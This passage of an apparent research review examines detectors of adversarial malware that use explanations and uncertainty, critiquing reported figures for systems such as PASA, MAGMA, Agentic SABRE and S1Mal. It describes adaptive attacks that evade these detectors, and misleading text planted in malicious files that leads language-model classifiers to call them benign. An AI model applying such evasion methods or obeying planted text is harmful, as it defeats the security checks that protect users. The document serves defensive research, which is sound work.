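$$D(x)=\frac1F\sum_{i=1}^{F}\bigl|\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')\bigr| ,$$

where $F$ is the number of features and $x'$ is the altered input. A second statistic measures how many of the top features stay the same. The basic detector raises an alarm if drift is high or the overlap is low. A more flexible one feeds several such measures into a logistic regression.

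With 100 inputs, the basic detector had an AUC of 0.82 for the LSTM and 0.75 for the GRU, and the logistic regression had 0.88 and 0.87. In a test with 2,000 inputs and a faster version of SHAP, the basic detector's AUC was 0.70 and 0.73. Maseno and colleagues consider the larger test more credible and recommend using drift only as an additional signal. Some of the drift in the smaller test may be noise, since SHAP estimates can differ between runs on the same input.

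A defender could not use this detector as it stands, because calculating drift requires the original version of the altered traffic, and anyone who had both versions could compare them directly.

The AUC measures how well the detector separated successful alterations from failed ones, not how well it detected altered traffic. In the smaller test, an input counted as adversarial if the alteration changed the network's prediction, and as normal if it did not. The published rates for the larger test imply that 37% of inputs counted as adversarial for the LSTM and 47% for the GRU, which match the shares of predictions that the attack changed. The false-positive rates that Maseno and colleagues report, about 15% and 14%, are therefore for failed alterations, not ordinary traffic.

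### Attackers who take explanations into account

An attacker can manipulate an explanation along with a prediction. Bhusal and colleagues cite earlier work in which altered images fooled a classifier while their attributions still resembled those of normal images. They report that plain gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation are vulnerable to this attack, and argue that integrated gradients are harder to manipulate. Their own attack on integrated gradients achieved a 43% overlap with the original image's attributions, compared with about 50% in earlier work on plain gradients, but the difference is small and the figures come from separate experiments. Maseno and colleagues cite evidence that LIME and SHAP can also be made to give plausible but misleading explanations.

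Only Yang et al. and Bhusal et al. tested an adaptive attacker. Yang et al. assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector and that the detector's threshold flagged 5% of natural images. 93% of the attacks fooled both the classifier and the basic detector, which uses only the output layer. With ML-LOO as the detector, 36% fooled both, and the average alteration was more than three times as large as without a detector.

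This result is better than most in the literature on images, but 36% is a minimum. The attack could not target the interquartile range directly, so it targeted the standard deviation as an approximation. Carlini and Wagner's first adapted attack on dropout also looked unsuccessful until they improved it. And larger alterations deter attackers less in malware than in images.

Bhusal and colleagues attacked PASA on CIFAR-10, again with full knowledge. Every altered image still fooled the classifier. PASA's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.75 when the attack imitated the original image's attributions, to 0.76 when it imitated the network's output, and to 0.69 when it did both. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the drop to 0.69 would reduce the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate from about 72% to 5%.

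The alterations were barely larger than before. The attack took 28 seconds per image instead of 0.07, which Bhusal and colleagues consider an advantage of PASA. But that delay is unlikely to deter an attacker who needs only one working file. A better attack may also exist, because this one imitated normal attributions, while PASA measures how attributions change under noise. The researchers did not repeat the test on network traffic.

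Fidel and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work, and noted that SHAP values are hard to target because an attacker cannot calculate their gradients. An attacker may still be able to use an approximation, which was enough to partly evade ML-LOO even though the gradients of its interquartile range cannot be calculated either. Ben Hmida and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks on NeuroTrace, and called them a crucial next step. Maseno and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knew about the explanations.

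Attackers can also use explanations as a guide. The few-pixel attack in Yang and colleagues' tests chooses pixels using a saliency map, which uses gradients to show which pixels matter most. Amich and Eshete's attacker used LIME, and Demetrio and colleagues used integrated gradients to attack MalConv. Keeping explanations secret may not prevent this, because an attacker who can train a similar classifier can use explanations of that one instead. However, Warnecke and colleagues found that these explanations may differ from the original classifier's.

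## Recent systems that act on uncertainty or explanations

The detectors described so far only output a score or a flag. Four designs from 2025 and 2026 also act on the result by sending the file for closer automatic inspection, declining to classify it, or queuing it for an analyst.

### Closer inspection of uncertain files

*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) presents a Windows defence based on the assumption that a classifier is less certain about adversarial malware than about benign files. The defence runs a neural network ten times on a file's EMBER features with Monte Carlo dropout and uses the variance of the outputs as the file's uncertainty, $U$.

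The uncertainty determines how coarsely the defence rounds the features, which is meant to erase small changes made by an attacker. The features keep 8 bits of precision if $U$ is below 0.1, 6 bits if it is between 0.1 and 0.3, and 4 bits if it is higher. If $U$ also exceeds a separate threshold, which the system adjusts as it runs, a second classifier scores 368 simpler features, such as byte counts and section headers. The final probability is

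$$p=(1-\sigma(U))\,p_{\text{main}}+\sigma(U)\,p_{\text{second}},$$

where $\sigma$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1.

Suppose an altered malicious file has an uncertainty of 0.2. The defence rounds its features to 6 bits, and the main network gives it a 10% chance of being malicious, while the second classifier gives it 90%. With the standard sigmoid, the second classifier's weight is $\sigma(0.2) \approx 0.55$, so the final probability is about 54% and the defence classifies the file as malicious.

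It is not entirely clear from the formulas how much uncertainty matters. The standard sigmoid gives the second classifier half the weight even when $U$ is zero. If $U$ is the variance of a single probability, it cannot exceed 0.25, so no file would reach the upper threshold of 0.3. Summing the variances of both classes would allow values up to 0.5.

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi used 600,000 EMBER files for training and 200,000 for testing. The table shows the average success rate of their attacks on feature vectors and the prediction time relative to an undefended network.

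| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 1.00 |
| Second classifier only | 42.1% | 1.40 |
| Adaptive rounding only | 44.5% | 1.30 |
| Both, fixed thresholds | 38.8% | 1.85 |
| Both, adjusting thresholds | 34.4% | 1.76 |
| Existing method that reduces feature precision | 58.2% | 1.3 |
| Adversarial training | 28.6% | 10.0 |

Both components helped, but both depend on uncertainty, so removing one of them does not isolate the contribution of uncertainty. Measuring that would require a comparison with a version that sends either every file or the same number of randomly chosen files to the second classifier. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi also do not report how many files exceeded the thresholds, or whether altered files had higher uncertainty than benign ones. In Doan and colleagues' Android tests, dropout uncertainty was usually lower on vectors altered by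 projected gradient descent.

An adaptive attack that took the rounding and dropout into account succeeded 31.5% of the time, below the ordinary attacks' average of 34.4%. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well as the best ordinary attack, which succeeded 37.2% of the time, so the adaptive attack was probably too weak to be a good test. Another test checked whether altered files kept a valid structure, and its published success rate was 24.9%. Based on the numbers in the published table, the calculation seems to have multiplied by the share of valid files twice. Multiplying once gives about 27%.

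The defence caught 93% of ordinary malware, but it also flagged far too many benign files for most uses, between 9% and 11% depending on how one reads the paper's definition of accuracy.

The published cost is $235 per million files, compared with $133 for no defence and $1,334 for adversarial training. But $133 is the price of renting the graphics processor for 24 hours. At the published speed of 11,638 files a second, a million files would take 86 seconds and cost about 13 cents, not counting feature extraction. The $1,334 figure is also doubtful, because adversarial training makes training slower but normally doesn't change prediction speed.

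### Five votes from one language model

Karbab (2026), in *Quantifiable Uncertainty*, measures uncertainty by the disagreement among repeated language-model judgements. The system, MAGMA, converts a Windows file into assembly code and approximate source code. It selects up to five of the file's most complex functions and, for each, finds the ten most similar functions in a library of labelled examples. Gemma 3, an open language model, then judges the evidence five times, with random sampling so that its answers can differ.

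MAGMA calculates the strength of the evidence as $mW$, where $m$ is the share of votes for "malicious" and $W$ is the similarity of the retrieved functions. The conflict score is the entropy of the votes in bits. MAGMA calls a file malicious if the strength is above 0.6 and benign if it is below 0.4. It declines to decide if the strength falls in between or the conflict score is at least 0.8. The table shows every possible vote for a file with a similarity of 0.85, which is about average.

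| Votes for malicious | Conflict score | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 | 0.85 | Malicious |
| 4 of 5 | 0.72 | 0.68 | Malicious |
| 3 of 5 | 0.97 | 0.51 | Declined |
| 2 of 5 | 0.97 | 0.34 | Declined |
| 1 of 5 | 0.72 | 0.17 | Benign |
| 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 | Benign |

MAGMA's conflict score has only three possible values, so every threshold between 0.73 and 0.97 declines the same files. Yet Karbab reports that MAGMA declined 4.2% of files at a threshold of 0.80 and 0.5% at thresholds of 0.95 or more. The 0.5% figure makes sense only if the threshold was above 0.97, where no vote can cause a file to be declined. At thresholds of 0.60 or less, which also decline files with 4–1 votes, MAGMA declined 14.8%.

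MAGMA's accuracy on a test set of about 8,200 files was 98.4%, compared with 97.2% for ResNeXt+, a network that classifies files by treating them as images. But the 98.4% matches the error rates at MAGMA's default threshold, where it declined to classify 4.2% of the files. When it declined only 0.5%, its error rates were 3.2% on benign files and 4.1% on malware, so its accuracy was below 97%. Its lead over ResNeXt+ may therefore come from skipping hard files, an option ResNeXt+ did not have.

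The experiments on MAGMA included no attack. Karbab claims a 4.2-point improvement in accuracy against evasion attempts, but that figure is MAGMA's lead over MalConv on the ordinary test files. The threat model describes an attacker who tries to keep the votes in agreement, but nobody has tested MAGMA against such an attacker.

The five votes are also a narrow measure of uncertainty because they come from one model with the same weights and evidence. They can all be wrong in the same way, much like the ensembles that Li and colleagues attacked. *ALIBI* (2026) tested misleading text inside 35 malicious Windows files. Gemini 2.5 Pro confidently called 30 of them benign, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Different models could therefore disagree about a file even when repeated votes from one model agree.

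The amount of disagreement also depends on the model. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) found that random sampling changed 1.9% of one language model's malware decisions and 15.2% of another's. A threshold chosen for one model may therefore not suit another.

### A ranked queue with a consistency check

*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) describes a system that ranks files for analysts. So far, Alharbi and Syed have published the design and a test plan, but no results.

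Files arrive as feature vectors in weekly batches of 45,000. A detector scores each file, and a calibration step turns the score into a probability, which sets the file's place in the queue. An attribution method such as SHAP or LIME then picks the features that contributed most. A hand-made table links these features to techniques in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, or to entries in a similar catalogue of malware behaviours.

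The system compares these techniques with the ones that capa, a rule-based analysis tool, found in the same file. If $M$ is the set of techniques from the explanation and $R$ is the set from capa, the consistency score is

$$C=\frac{2\,|M\cap R|}{|M|+|R|}.$$

If the explanation points to three techniques and capa found four, with two in common, the score is $4/7$, or 0.57. A low score may mean that the explanation is wrong, or that the table or capa's rules are incomplete.

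Finally, the system raises a drift flag if the detector's score is unusual compared with the scores of earlier files that received the same label. The analyst sees the flag next to the explanation, but the flag does not change the file's place in the queue. An adversarial malware example with a very low score would therefore end up near the bottom even if it is flagged, and an analyst with limited time might never reach it.

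Alharbi and Syed plan to test the system on 540,000 files from the last twelve weeks of EMBER2024. In one test, they will check whether the consistency score separates right predictions from wrong ones, but only for files at the top of each week's queue. Successful evasions would mostly be further down the queue. The plan includes no altered files, and Alharbi and Syed explicitly exclude adaptive attackers.

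### Partial membership in several classes

*PAC-X* (Saqib, Fung and Charland, January 2026) presents a classifier developed mainly at McGill University. It is based on the observation that malware can resemble several families and also contain many benign features.

For each file, PAC-X's neural network gives every class a probability, for example 60% benign and 30% for one malware family. The file's partial memberships in several classes are these probabilities, which add up to 1. Each class has its own feature weights, so an analyst can see what supports the second most likely class as well as the first. For the explanation only, PAC-X also divides each feature's range into overlapping intervals called fuzzy sets, and shows which kinds of training files fell into the sets closest to the new file's value.

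In the paper's main example, the network classified a Windows file as benign. One influential feature was a list of invalid email addresses. Two of the three closest fuzzy sets contained only benign files, but the third also contained two malware families, so Saqib and colleagues recommend further investigation. They then found strings such as "@pdata" and "0@xdata" in the file and suggest a link to those families. These strings are probably not email addresses. Many ordinary Windows programs have sections named .pdata and .xdata, and a program that searches for text can easily pick up those names. The explanation's reason for looking more closely may therefore apply to many benign files.

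PAC-X has no rule for when to flag a file, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. Saqib and colleagues used data from 4,990 Windows files and 11,598 Android apps. They altered Windows files with an obfuscation tool and raised the counts of benign system calls in the Android data. They do not report how many files they altered or how many evaded the classifier, and they did not test PAC-X against an adaptive attacker.

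The main measure divides how much explanations differ between classes by how much they differ within a class. After the alterations, its average rose from 2.28 to 2.82 on Windows and from 0.31 to 1.41 on Android. The explanations became more distinctive by this measure, but they may not have pointed to the alterations or helped an analyst notice an evasion.

### Block, quarantine, run or ask

None of these four designs blocks or quarantines a file just because its classification is uncertain. Karbab advises against blocking, because legitimate software with a custom packer can also split the votes. Quarantine does less damage than deletion, since someone can release the file later, but the user still has to wait.

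A sandbox, an isolated environment for running files, seems well suited to detecting adversarial malware. The altered file must still do its harm, so running it may reveal malicious behaviour that its static features don't show. But some malware stays inactive when it detects a sandbox, and running every flagged file takes time. None of the papers measures the burden of quarantining files or running them in a sandbox.

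They also do not measure the cost of an analyst's time, although some report how many files an analyst would receive. MAGMA takes about 42 seconds per file on a workstation with six graphics processors, so Karbab proposes it only for the roughly 0.1% of files that simpler tools cannot settle. Out of a million files, MAGMA would process 1,000 in about 12 hours and leave about 42 undecided. Running it on all million would take more than a year and leave about 42,000 undecided.

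*Agentic SABRE* (Kabuye, Issac and Neera, 2026) lets a detector act by itself. Two neural networks detect ransomware, one from static file data and the other from records of disk and memory activity. Each makes 30 dropout passes, and the system uses the larger of their two standard deviations as the uncertainty. It contains a threat automatically if the risk is at least 0.99 and the uncertainty is at most 0.229. It sends other cases to an analyst if the risk is at least 0.999999 or the uncertainty is above 0.458, and allows the rest.

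With these thresholds, the system automatically contained about 2% of cases and sent 72% to analysts on one dataset and 93% on the other. Few organisations could review that many cases. The system might still miss successful evasions, because a case with a low risk score reaches an analyst only if its uncertainty is above 0.458, which is close to 0.5, the highest possible standard deviation for a probability.

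Kabuye and colleagues also simulated evasion by changing the recorded activity. At most, this reduced detection from 87.9% to 81.7%, while average uncertainty rose only from 0.072 to 0.074. The share of cases sent to analysts rose from 8.8% to 10.2%, much less than detection fell. A milder version of the same change lowered uncertainty to 0.059. The simulated attacker did not know the thresholds.

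### Do explanations add anything to uncertainty?

Researchers could test whether explanations add information beyond uncertainty by comparing adversarial malware with benign files of similar uncertainty and checking whether an explanation-based score still tells them apart. Nobody appears to have done this for malware. Bhusal and colleagues came close with PASA, but they tested the separate contributions of predictions and attributions only on images.

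The four designs do not provide such a test either. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi use no explanations. Alharbi and Syed and PAC-X both show analysts an explanation next to a drift flag or class probabilities, but neither paper reports what happens when either is missing. MAGMA's decision rule combines vote disagreement with evidence that an analyst can inspect. Removing the retrieved functions lowered accuracy from 98.4% to 79.7%, but those functions are the main information the language model uses, so the drop is weak evidence about whether explanations can serve as a warning sign. SABRE produces its explanations after the decision, so they cannot influence it.

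*DeepXplain* (2026) describes a system that defends networks against intrusions. During training, an explanation signal rewards the system for basing decisions on the relevant evidence. Removing this signal lowered the average F1 score from 0.915 to 0.900. The explanations therefore helped only slightly, and they were used to train the system, not to raise alarms about individual files.

Basciano and colleagues ran the most informative test on malware. They used a language model that answers fixed questions about a text with probabilities instead of written replies. Static analysis tools produced the text, which described a Windows file. The basic detector used the model's internal representation of this description. The extended detector, S1Mal, also used the model's answers to 32 questions about behaviour, such as whether the program writes code into another running process.

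| Test | Basic detector | With the 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malware caught at 0.1% false positives | 46.6% | 59.2% |
| Malware caught at the threshold set for 1% | 90.9% | 93.5% |
| Malware caught after adding misleading text | 72.0% | 52.0% |
| Benign files flagged after adding misleading text | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| Malware caught after 5% harmless padding | 64.0% | 85.6% |

The answers helped on unaltered files and against padding, but they made the detector easier to fool with misleading text. The same text caused fewer false alarms with S1Mal, though the percentages represent 10 and 4 of only 43 files. The first row is also uncertain, because a false-positive rate of 0.1% allowed six false alarms among the 6,126 benign files, and the threshold was chosen on the test set. All the alterations changed the description, and none was tailored to the detector.

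S1Mal can also decline to classify files whose score is close to the threshold. It left 6.0% of files undecided, compared with 7.6% for the basic detector, but slightly more of its decisions were wrong (1.6% against 1.3%). Readable evidence can improve a detector, but the 32 answers are extra inputs and do not explain a decision the detector has already made. The experiment also did not test whether the answers help distinguish an attack from a benign file when the detector is equally uncertain about both.

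Some evidence from outside malware suggests that explanation and uncertainty signals could complement each other. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) compared several signals for detecting attacks on text. One came from removing names from the input and checking the effect, much as leave-one-out attribution does, and another came from the model's confidence. Against misleading sentences of a kind not used to build the defence, removing names had an AUC of 0.95 and confidence had 0.69. Against unusual characters and floods of text, removing names had 0.46 and confidence had 0.84.

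An alarm that responds to either signal might catch both kinds of attack, but it would also raise the false alarms of both. If each signal alone flags 1% of benign files, the combination could flag up to 2%. A fair comparison would therefore set the combined alarm and each single signal to the same total false-alarm rate.
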